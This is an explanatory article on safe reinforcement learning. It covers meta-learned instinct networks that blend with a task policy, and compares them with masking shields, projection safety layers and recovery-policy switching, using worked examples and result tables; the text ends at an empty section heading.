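# Meta-learned instinct networks and safety layers kept separate from the adapting policy

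## Safe learning on new tasks and the case for a separate protective module

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network that controls a robot or a simulated body, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score and shifts towards behaviour that scores better. On a physical machine, a bad trial can break something or hurt someone, and each new task brings this risk back because it requires new trials. To address this, some designers split the agent into two parts. A *task policy* chooses actions to earn reward and changes when a new task arrives. A *protective module*, usually built or trained beforehand, can veto, replace or alter those actions for safety. Instinct networks are protective modules that are trained on many tasks and then stay fixed while the task policy learns.

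### A robot, a hidden goal and four hazards

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, introduced instinct networks and tested them in a simple world. A robot starts at the centre of a flat floor with four no-go zones. It cannot see the goal, which lies towards one of the four corners. The goal moves between tasks while the zones stay fixed.

The *state* is the robot's current position plus eight range-finder readings that show how near the no-go zones are. An *action* is a move of at most 0.1 units along each axis. After every move the robot receives a *reward*, here minus its remaining distance to the goal, with another 10 points subtracted if the step is inside a no-go zone. Each such step is a *violation*. An episode ends when the robot comes within 0.01 units of the goal or after 20 steps, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Many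 methods also discount rewards, shrinking each one a little for every step of delay. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions.

Since the robot cannot see the goal, it has to move around to find out which actions lead to reward. Usually, the network outputs an average action, and the robot samples its actual action from a bell curve around that average. This randomness is called *exploration noise*. A *policy gradient* method runs a batch of these noisy episodes and slightly adjusts the network's weights to make actions followed by a high return more probable and actions followed by a low return less probable. Without the noise, the robot would always do the same thing in the same place, and the method would have no different actions to compare.

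### A budget for harm, or a rule for every step

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process: states, actions, rewards and *dynamics*, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function, for instance 1 for each step in a no-go zone and 0 elsewhere, and a cost budget $d$. The agent must then solve

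$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) limits a policy's expected cost, which is an average over runs, so a policy can meet the limit and still enter unsafe cells in some runs. In the paper's 49-cell grid, entering an unsafe cell has a cost of 10, each step of delay multiplies that cost by 0.9, and the limit is 1.5. An unsafe entry five steps into a run therefore has a cost of about 5.9. A policy that makes that one entry in a quarter of its runs meets the limit, because its average cost is just under 1.5.

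A safety rule that must hold at every step is stricter than a limit on the average, because safe steps cannot offset a violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a rule as $h(x_t) \le 0$ for all $t \ge 0$, where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $h$ is positive exactly when the state is unsafe. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for meeting this requirement, gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface.

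The difference also appears in practice. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) gave a simulated running robot a speed limit and trained one version of it under an expected-cost constraint. Its violations fell compared with an unconstrained agent's but stayed well above zero. This result comes from one constrained baseline over three random seeds, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how large it is in general.

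A safety requirement can apply only to the finished policy or to every policy the agent runs while learning. For a physical robot, the second matters more. Ni and Kamgarpour use "safe exploration" to mean that every policy the agent deploys while learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit, so individual runs can still enter unsafe cells.

### Meta-training

Learning each new goal from scratch takes many episodes, which gives the agent many chances to go wrong. *Meta-training* is training over many tasks so that later *adaptation*, the change in behaviour on a new task, is fast. An inner loop learns a single task briefly, and an outer loop around it measures how well that went and improves the starting point for the inner loop.

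The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Let $\theta$ be the policy's initial weights and $L_i$ its loss on task $i$, which is the expected return with the sign reversed. The inner loop takes one step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

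The outer loop then changes the initial weights, with step size $\beta$, to lower the loss *after* that step, summed over tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

When the goal is in one of four corners and the robot cannot see it, MAML looks for weights from which a single update sends the robot to whichever corner gives the reward. A policy trained to do passably on all tasks at once might well learn to hover in the middle instead. In Finn and colleagues' tests on a flat floor with goals at random points, MAML adapted much faster than conventional pretraining, and the advantage appeared after just one update. On simulated running robots, pretraining was in some cases worse than starting from random weights.

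Grbic and Risi added hazards to a floor that originally had none, which exposes a gap in the MAML objective. To compute the inner step, the robot must first run noisy episodes with the initial weights $\theta$, but the outer sum contains only the loss at $\theta_i'$, after the update. Even if the reward includes a hazard penalty, a violation during those first episodes affects the outer loss only through the update it produces. Grbic and Risi therefore also counted these violations in the outer loop's score.

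Some methods adapt without changing weights. They condition the policy on recent experience, which a second network uses to estimate the task. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), a follow-up to the instinct network, gives the heavy computation required by meta-training's two nested loops as a reason to look for something simpler.

### What goes wrong on a new task

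The noise added to the policy's actions is the most direct source of harm. Grbic and Risi initially set its standard deviation to 0.05 on each axis, half the largest permitted move. Suppose the robot is 0.05 units from the edge of a no-go zone and its policy's average action runs parallel to that edge. About one noise draw in six would move it into the zone. This would happen just as often if the network had learned exactly where the zone is, because the noise is added after the network produces its output. In Grbic and Risi's tests, agents that learned the task from random weights averaged 75.9 violations over roughly 4,000 steps of practice.

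The obvious remedy is a penalty in the reward, but someone has to choose its size. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) note that when a robot reaches for a target among obstacles, a low collision penalty can produce reckless movement and a high one can discourage exploration. In the running example, an episode spent standing still at the centre earns about −12.7. Two steps in a no-go zone subtract 20, so any episode that contains them scores worse than standing still, and a learner may settle for not moving. If the penalty is cut to a hundredth, the same two steps subtract only 0.2. One extra step at a distance of 0.3 from the goal subtracts more than that, so cutting through the zone can score better than walking round it.

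Patient tuning cannot always find the right penalty coefficient, because sometimes none exists. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \varepsilon$. If a penalty replaces the limit, so that the task is to minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$, the minimum is always at an end of the interval. For $c$ below 1 it is $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For $c$ above 1 it is 0, which satisfies the limit with room to spare but gives the worst possible value of the objective. Even where a good coefficient exists, each attempt to find it takes a full training run, and on a physical robot each run would bring its own violations. Ramirez and colleagues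 prefer a weight that adjusts during training, rising while the agent exceeds the limit and falling when there is slack.

*ROSARL* (2023) removes much of the guesswork from setting penalties for unsafe states. It derives a penalty in closed form, proves that the behaviour an agent learns under it minimises the probability of reaching those states, and offers a way to estimate the penalty during learning. However, the proof covers only the learned behaviour, and a robot on a new task must also stay safe while it learns. The caution it learns from a penalty is also stored in the same weights that must change for the next goal, so later updates can erase it.

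### The premises of separation

A separate module addresses these difficulties by acting between the policy and the motors, where it can stop a bad draw of noise from becoming a bad move. If its weights are *frozen*, meaning that adaptation does not update them, learning about goals cannot change its rule. The rule's usefulness on a new task depends on whether the hazards are common to all tasks, whether the module can perceive them on the new one, and whether a safe action is available whenever it intervenes.

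Grbic and Risi explicitly assume that the set of hazardous states is the same for every task the agent will meet. This is reasonable for holes in a floor, but less so where the task itself determines what counts as harm. For example, a module that forbids letting go of a glass in mid-air suits most household work but would prevent a robot from dropping one into a recycling bin. Hazards that are the same for every task can also conflict with the task's goal. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3, but the speed limit was 1.5, so about half the possible targets were forbidden.

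The running example is designed to make perception easy. The goal is hidden, but the range-finders register the zones in the same way on every task, so what the module learned on old tasks still applies. It must still learn how close to a zone is too close. Grbic and Risi define a hazard's neighbourhood as the states from which some sequence of actions might lead into the hazard. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly the whole floor, since the robot can walk into a zone from anywhere. A useful module needs a narrower margin, and the right margin depends on the dynamics. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, for example, the unsafe cells never move, but the chance that the robot slips in a random direction varies between tasks. The best route runs straight up the fourth column, between unsafe cells in the third and fifth, when slips are rare, but goes round the edge when they are common. A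 module that registers only positions cannot distinguish these tasks, so Li and colleagues define safety over the physical state together with the agent's current belief about which task it faces.

On the flat floor, the robot also always has a safe action outside the zones, because it has no momentum and can simply stay still. For a car at speed on ice, every available action may end in a collision by the time an obstacle is close. Li and colleagues' framework gives a precise version of the premise that a safe action is available. For each state and belief, they define the highest probability, over all ways of continuing, that the agent never enters an unsafe state. For the premise to hold, this probability must still be close to 1 when the module steps in. A good module must therefore act early, while a way out exists, which means interrupting some actions that would have turned out harmless.

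### Constraining the policy itself

The alternative to a separate protective module is to keep a single policy and restrict how it may change. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction in the older literature, between agents with a separate safety monitor and "end-to-end" agents that solve the constrained problem as a whole.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, meta-train a starting policy that must meet the cost limits on every training task. On a new task, each update raises the probability of actions with better-than-average reward and lowers that of actions with higher-than-average cost, using weights recomputed for that task. They prove that if the starting policy is safe, every updated policy keeps its expected cost within budget. They describe this in the abstract as constraint satisfaction "at every step", where a step is a policy update rather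 than a robot's move. A strict limit on the starting policy guarantees safety, but it guarantees near-optimal reward only relative to a more cautious benchmark. A looser limit allows comparison with the true optimum but lets cost exceed the budget by a bounded amount.

Ni and Kamgarpour point out that this guarantee assumes a known test task, which their own method does not require. During training, their method prepares one policy that is safe on all tasks and a set of candidate policies that earn higher rewards. On a new task, the agent starts with the safe policy and mixes in a candidate with a probability that grows as the observed rewards and costs match the predictions. It discards candidates whose results don't match. On ten test grids, the method stayed within the cost limit and lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of three rival methods, one of which was Xu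 and Zhu's. Their guarantee holds only with high probability. The agent also chooses between the two policies just once, at the start of each run, so some runs consist entirely of a candidate that might exceed the cost limit if used alone.

Both methods do without the module, but they still need a policy that is safe across all tasks before adaptation begins, which is similar to the module's assumption that hazards are common across tasks. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's bound, halving the margin by which that policy meets the safety limits at least quadruples the data the agent needs on the new task. Safety training and a separate module can also be combined. Li and colleagues train their task policy under a safety constraint and still override its actions when a learned estimate indicates they are unsafe. They did not compare this with methods like Xu and Zhu's because they could not get those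 to perform satisfactorily within the same amount of practice.

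## How a protective module changes the action a policy proposes

A protective module that overrides the task policy has a trigger, which determines whether the module intervenes on a given step, and a substitution rule, which determines what the motors receive instead. Designers can combine the two fairly freely. The trigger may be a logical check, a predicted distance to a limit or a learned estimate of risk. The substitute may be another action from the policy's own list, the nearest allowed action, the output of a second policy or a mixture of two actions.

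To compare them, suppose the robot on the flat floor has a no-go zone 0.03 units to its right, and its task policy proposes the move (0.08, 0.02), which is 0.08 units to the right and 0.02 upwards. A move is safe only if its first component is at most 0.03, so the module must intervene.

### Masking unsafe actions

When the policy chooses from a finite list, the module can delete the unsafe actions and let the policy choose among the rest. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 to (0.08, 0.02), 0.3 to (0.02, 0.08), 0.1 to standing still and 0.1 to (−0.08, 0.02). If the first move is unsafe, deleting it leaves a total of 0.5. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, which here gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A softer variant only lowers the probability of risky actions.

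The hard part is knowing which actions to delete, because a harmless-looking action can make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the answer in advance from written safety rules and a coarse model of the environment. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. It drains at 0 to 1 litre per second and fills at 1 to 2 litres per second while its inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step"). With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

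$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

An algorithm translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks what the rules still require. A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes what the tank can do. For instance, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The two automata define a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the next water level and the agent picks the valve setting. The agent loses if the play breaks a rule.

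Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain how to solve such a game in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm starts from the states that break a rule and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state already marked, and it repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the agent in unmarked states, whatever the environment does next. In the tank, this rules out opening the valve above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres, which would take a level of 94 to the limit. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

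Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks the rules in any environment that fits the abstraction. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. Both proofs hold for any task policy, so the policy can change freely while the shield stays in place. But they depend on the abstraction, so the guarantee would no longer hold if the real valve let in 3 litres per second. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield also cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

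A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe, which also works with a finished policy that cannot be modified. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank its actions so the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. If the robot ranks its four moves by probability, the shield skips (0.08, 0.02) and executes (0.02, 0.08).

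When no action is completely safe, a shield can permit actions whose risk is below a threshold, but checking each action separately may not limit the total risk. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of an accident over four steps, and one action has a 6% chance of causing one each time it is taken. Könighofer and colleagues' probabilistic shield permits an action if the safest possible behaviour afterwards would keep the risk within the limit. It would therefore permit this action at every step, and a policy that took it four times would have an accident in about 22% of runs.

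Continuous actions pose a different problem because the module has no list of actions to check. It can keep drawing actions from the policy until one passes, but this may take many draws. Suppose the robot's rightward component can run from −0.1 to 0.1, and only values from −0.1 to 0.03 are safe. If the policy's average move is (0.08, 0.02) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on each axis, only about one draw in six passes. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole range of actions to fit within the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so the module must use −0.03 to 0.03. The proposal becomes (0.024, 0.02), which is safe, but the robot can no longer back away from the zone by more than 0.03 per step.

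### Projecting to the nearest allowed action

Projection suits continuous actions better because it makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a *safety layer* on top of the policy network to do this. Nobody has to write down the dynamics. The layer relies on a learned model of a *safety signal*, a measured quantity such as a temperature that must stay at or below a limit $C$:

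$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s; w)^\top a.$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the signal now, $\bar c(s')$ is the signal one step later, and $g$ is a small neural network with weights $w$. For each component of the action $a$, it outputs how strongly that component moves the signal. The prediction is linear in the action, although the sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways. Training minimises the squared prediction error over recorded steps:

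$$\min_w \sum_{(s,a,s')} \big(\bar c(s') - \bar c(s) - g(s; w)^\top a\big)^2.$$

Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a network with ten hidden units was enough for the prediction model. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to safety. When each episode repeated a single random action, the model predicted better but the safety layer performed worse, because its performance depended on how broadly the training episodes explored.

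Given a proposed action $\mu$, the layer solves

$$\min_a \tfrac12 \lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s) + g^\top a \le C.$$

If $\mu$ breaks the limit, the nearest allowed action lies exactly on the boundary. To find it, introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and form the Lagrangian

$$L(a, \lambda) = \tfrac12 \lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 + \lambda\big(\bar c(s) + g^\top a - C\big).$$

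Setting its derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = \mu - \lambda g$, so the correction runs directly against the direction that raises the signal fastest. Substituting this into the boundary condition $\bar c(s) + g^\top a = C$ gives

$$\lambda = \left[\frac{g^\top \mu + \bar c(s) - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+, \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda g,$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A safe proposal gives $\lambda = 0$ and passes unchanged.

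For the robot, let the signal be its distance to the right of its current position. Then $\bar c(s) = 0$, $C = 0.03$ and $g = (1, 0)$. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.08 - 0.03 = 0.05$, so the executed action is (0.08, 0.02) − 0.05 × (1, 0) = (0.03, 0.02), with the upward component unchanged.

The correction is only as accurate as $g$. If the network had learned a sensitivity of 0.8 instead of 1, the layer would allow a rightward move of 0.0375 and the robot would enter the zone. Dalal and colleagues leave a margin by starting corrections 0.1 units from the walls of a box one unit wide and 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor of the same width. The margin also allows for inertia, which a one-step model cannot account for.

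With several limits, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if no more than one limit matters at a time. But if another zone restricted the upward component to 0.01, the layer would still output (0.03, 0.02) and the robot would enter that zone. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging such limits into one signal, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls. Corners caused no trouble in their tests. Across four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, the safety layer had no violations, while a significant share of episodes ended in a violation under every penalty setting they tried. This is good evidence for those tasks but not proof, since the learned model could be wrong in states the tests never reached.

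A hard guarantee requires a constraint that is proven to keep the system safe. A *control barrier function* can provide one. It is a function of the state that sets a limit on actions, and the system stays inside a safe set as long as each action is within that limit. Krasowski and colleagues note that such functions are difficult to find, especially when obstacles move.

*FAITH* (2026) points out that staying close to the proposed action does not maximise reward, even when the constraint is correct. The projected move also leaves the robot at the edge of the zone, where it can go no further right. Krasowski and colleagues found in experiments that repeated projection to the border could quickly leave very few safe actions. If none remain, projection has no solution and does not identify the least harmful action. Different proposals can also produce the same executed move, as (0.08, 0.02)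 and (0.05, 0.02) do here. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, and it gives the policy less information to learn from.

### Switching to a recovery policy

The safety layer predicts one step ahead, which is too late for a robot that needs several steps to stop. A *safety critic* estimates risk further ahead, and it learns from experience without a model of the dynamics. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it as the discounted probability of a future failure if the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Let $c_t$ be 1 if $s_t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. If episodes end at the first violation, then

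$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the probability of a violation. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a violation that is certain to occur in three steps counts as only 0.51, so the discount affects how early the critic gives a warning.

The critic is a neural network $Q_\phi$ with weights $\phi$. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train it with the loss

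$$J(\phi) = \tfrac12\Big(Q_\phi(s_t, a_t) - \big[c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,\bar Q(s_{t+1}, a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network that keeps the target steady. Suppose the current state is safe, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the copy puts the risk at the next step at 0.5. The target is then 0.4. If the network's own estimate is 0.2, the loss is 0.02 and training raises the estimate. Over many such updates, knowledge of a violation spreads back to the states and actions that precede it. The data must therefore contain violations, which someone has to collect beforehand.

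A safety critic can serve as a mask, and Srinivasan and colleagues use it this way, giving zero probability to actions above a risk threshold. Recovery RL instead hands control to a recovery policy that trains only to lower the critic's estimate. With a threshold $\varepsilon$, the executed action is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_\phi(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon, \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

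This protective module's critic and recovery policy learn first from recorded data, then keep learning alongside the task policy. The task policy trains as if the environment had executed the action the policy proposed.

In the example, an accurate critic with $\gamma = 0.8$ gives the proposed move a risk of 0.8, because a violation is certain one step later. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over and might output (−0.06, 0.01), which moves the robot away from the zone. If the critic had wrongly estimated the risk at 0.2, the robot would have entered the zone. The rule tests only the proposed action, never the recovery action, and in most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations happened. Either the switch came too late or the recovery policy could not find a way out. In two tasks where a robot had to pull out a block without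 toppling its neighbours, a recovery method that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one without such a model.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its errors tend towards caution. Without a known model of the dynamics, this can lower the chance of failure in each episode but cannot rule it out.

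*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) obtains a stronger result with a trigger that adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following a fallback policy. The task policy acts only if the total is below the cost budget. With a budget of 1 and a cost of 0.6 so far, an action passes if the discounted estimate is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. This means an action passes only if the fallback could still take over afterwards without exceeding the budget. The paper proves that, with a chosen high probability, the agent meets its cost constraint in every episode. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the learned model's uncertainty estimates cover its actual errors.

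### Blending two actions

Masking, projection and switching all test the proposed action and leave it alone if it passes. Grbic and Risi's instinct network has no such test. It outputs an action of its own, $a_i$, and a suppression signal $s$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each component. The robot executes

$$a = s \odot a_p + (1 - s) \odot a_i,$$

where $a_p$ is the task policy's action and $\odot$ multiplies component by component.

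Suppose the policy proposes (0.08, 0.02), the instinct action is (−0.05, 0), and the suppression signal is (0.2, 0.9). The first component of the combined action is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.024, and the second is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.018. The robot moves slightly away from the zone and keeps most of its upward motion. If the first value of the signal is 0.7 instead, the first component becomes 0.056 − 0.015 = 0.041, and the robot enters the zone even though the instinct action points away from it. To keep the robot out with this proposal, the first value must be no higher than about 0.62. The formula doesn't enforce this limit, so training has to produce a low enough signal in every dangerous state.

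Blending can turn two safe actions into an unsafe one. If the task policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the instinct action would pass it on the right, an equal mixture steers the robot into it. Blending can also fail when the signal has a separate value for each component. Suppose a diagonal boundary limits the sum of the two components to 0.05. A policy action of (0.05, 0) and an instinct action of (0, 0.05) are both safe, but a signal of (1, 0) combines them into (0.05, 0.05), which exceeds the limit. However, blending takes little compute, always returns an action and can change gradually as the robot approaches a hazard.

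### What each form can guarantee

The table assumes the best case for each form. Weaker models or learned estimates weaken the guarantee accordingly.

| Form | Action executed in the example | What it must know | Strongest guarantee | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Another listed move, such as (0.02, 0.08) | Which actions are safe in each state, including their later consequences | No violations in any environment that fits the model | Discrete; continuous only with redrawing or simple safe ranges |
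| Projection | (0.03, 0.02) | How each component of the action affects the constraint | No violations if the constraint is valid and an allowed action always exists | Continuous |
| Switching | The recovery policy's move, such as (−0.06, 0.01) | The risk of the proposed action, and a fallback that works | No violations if both the check and the fallback are verified | Discrete or continuous |
| Blending | (−0.024, 0.018), or (0.041, 0.018) with a weaker signal | No explicit model; training must supply the instinct action and the signal | None | Continuous |

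Krasowski and colleagues' experiments suggest that the safety guarantee comes mainly from the check and much less from how the module intervenes. They tested masking, projection and replacement (which includes switching to a verified fallback) on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, using the same verified set of safe states for all three. Across five learning algorithms with ten seeds each, no protected agent had a violation, whereas unprotected agents still had some after their learning had settled. The form of intervention did affect reliability in practice, because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, and the module then needed a fallback controller anyway.

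The verified set requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. Without such a model, masking, projection and switching all lose their hard guarantee, so Krasowski and colleagues class both Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and Recovery RL as probabilistic methods. An instinct network could gain a hard guarantee if a verified check followed the blend. For example, projection would turn the unsafe action (0.041, 0.018) into (0.03, 0.018), but it would need the explicit safety model that the instinct network was designed to do without.

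## Instinct networks evolved together with a learning policy

An instinct network's safety depends on its training, because blending two actions does not guarantee safety by itself. Grbic and Risi based their training method on animal instincts, which are inherited and do not change as the animal learns during its lifetime. For example, six-month-old infants have an inborn fear of spiders and snakes, and rats avoid a compound in carnivore urine without having to learn to. In Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN), a genetic algorithm evolves the instinct network over many generations, while the task policy learns by trial and error within each simulated lifetime.

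### From two networks to one move

Both networks receive the robot's position and its range-finder readings. The robot executes the blend $a = s \odot a_p + (1 - s) \odot a_i$, where $a_p$ is the policy's action including its noise, $a_i$ is the instinct network's action, and $s$ is the suppression signal. The instinct network's output layer limits each component of $a_i$ to the range of a permitted move.

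The suppression signal also shrinks the noise, because the noise is part of $a_p$. If the policy's average action along one axis is $\mu$ and its noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the executed move has mean $s\mu + (1-s)a_i$ and standard deviation $s\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and no suppression, the robot that moves parallel to the edge of a no-go zone 0.05 units away enters the zone on about one draw in six. A signal of 0.5 and an instinct action of 0 reduce this to about one in 44. If the instinct action instead has a size of 0.05 and points away from the zone, the share falls to about one in 740.

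The task policy has one noise level per axis for the whole floor, so on its own it must explore as much beside a no-go zone as in the open. An instinct network can reduce the noise near the zones and leave it high in the open, where it helps the policy find the goal.

Grbic and Risi compare their design with intrinsic fear, an earlier method in which a separate module learns to predict imminent catastrophes. That prediction enters the learning objective, so it affects what the agent learns to do. The instinct network changes the agent's actions directly, so it can also counter harmful random noise on the step where it occurs.

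### A genetic algorithm around reinforcement learning

The genetic algorithm works on a population of 480 *genomes*. Each genome contains the initial weights of the task policy, its noise level, the weights of the instinct network and the learning rate that sets the size of the policy's updates. To score a genome, the algorithm runs the following routine for each of the four goals, which are at (0.45, 0.45) and its mirror images in the other three corners:

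1. Load the genome's initial policy, instinct network and learning rate.
2. Let the robot practise for 2,000 steps with noise, returning it to the centre after each episode, and record every violation.
3. Update the task policy from this practice and leave the instinct network frozen.
4. Run one more episode with the updated policy and no noise, and record the return.
5. Discard the updated policy weights before moving to the next goal.

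The update in step 3 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. The update is based on the actions the policy proposed, not the blended actions the robot executed.

Let $\theta$ be the initial policy weights, $\phi$ the instinct weights and $\theta_i'$ the policy weights after the update for goal $i$. The genome's score, or *fitness*, is then

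$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \big[ R_i(\theta_i', \phi) - 10\, n_i(\theta, \phi) \big],$$

where $R_i$ is the return in the final episode and $n_i$ the number of violations during practice. The return rewards genomes that learn quickly, and the penalty term rewards genomes that learn safely.

The 48 genomes with the highest fitness become parents. The algorithm fills the new population with copies of them that have small random changes, plus an unchanged copy of the single best genome. The standard deviation of the changes starts at 0.01 and gradually shrinks to 0.001. Unlike MAML's outer loop, the algorithm needs only a score for each genome, so it doesn't have to calculate how a small change in the initial weights would alter the result of the PPO update.

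Offspring inherit the parent's initial policy weights, not the weights it had after practice. If they inherited the practised weights, the offspring of a policy that had just learned to reach the top right corner would start out tending to go there, which would hurt them on the other three goals. Because the practised weights are discarded, a lineage can improve only by starting from weights that adapt well to all four goals.

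The size of the penalty affects what evolves first. A robot that stands still at the centre scores about −12.7 in the final episode. One that walks straight to the goal at full speed on a floor without hazards scores about −1.1. Perfect navigation therefore adds at most 11.6 points per goal, while a single violation in 2,000 steps of practice subtracts 10. In an evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi show in detail, the early agents avoided all four no-go zones but reached none of the goals. Later generations approached the goals while still avoiding the zones.

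This training takes a lot of computation and is unsafe at first. Scoring one generation takes 480 × 4 × 2,000 steps, or 3.84 million steps of practice. If genomes with random weights entered the zones as often as Grbic and Risi's untrained agents did, the first generation alone would have tens of thousands of violations. A random instinct network roughly halves the policy's moves, which probably lowers that number, but the training should still be done in a simulator. In the abstract of the published version, Grbic and Risi accordingly claim safe learning only for agents that have been through "an evolutionary training phase".

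### Results for five agents

Grbic and Risi then tested how well an agent could adapt to a goal after a single PPO update. They compared the complete MLIN agent with four others. The first came from the same genetic algorithm but never had an instinct network. The second, labelled "pure RL", started from random weights with no meta-training. The third was an MLIN agent with its instinct network removed, and the fourth was an MLIN agent that kept its instinct network but had its evolved policy replaced with random weights.

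| Agent | Distance score after one update | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MLIN | −3.9 ± 1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.2 |
| Meta-trained without an instinct network | −11.3 ± 10.4 | 0.03 ± 0.16 |
| Pure RL | −13.3 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 48.3 |
| MLIN with the instinct network removed | −8.2 ± 0.37 | 8.6 ± 2.0 |
| MLIN with a random policy | −13.7 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 6.6 |

The distance score is the negative sum of the robot's distances to the goal after each move, so scores closer to zero are better. All values are averages over 20 repetitions.

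The complete MLIN agent covered most of the gap between standing still and a perfect run, with almost no violations. The pure RL agent did slightly worse than a robot that never moves. The comparison shows how much faster the evolved agent adapts, but it is a weak test of ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually needs many updates. The pure RL agent also had a fixed learning rate of 0.01, while evolution had tuned MLIN's.

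An average of 0.05 over 20 repetitions amounts to one violation in total. The paper's abstract describes agents that learn "without colliding with any of the no-go zones", which slightly overstates this result. *Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), a two-page companion paper, more accurately describes them as learning "while minimizing collisions".

The violation rate is harder to establish because the reported lengths of practice conflict. Grbic and Risi say each agent practised for about 40 episodes and about 4,000 steps, but 40 episodes of at most 20 steps come to no more than 800. The pure RL agent was therefore in a no-go zone on about 2% of its steps if it took 4,000, or about 9% if it took 800. The comparison between agents holds either way, provided they all practised for the same time.

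### Equal safety, better navigation

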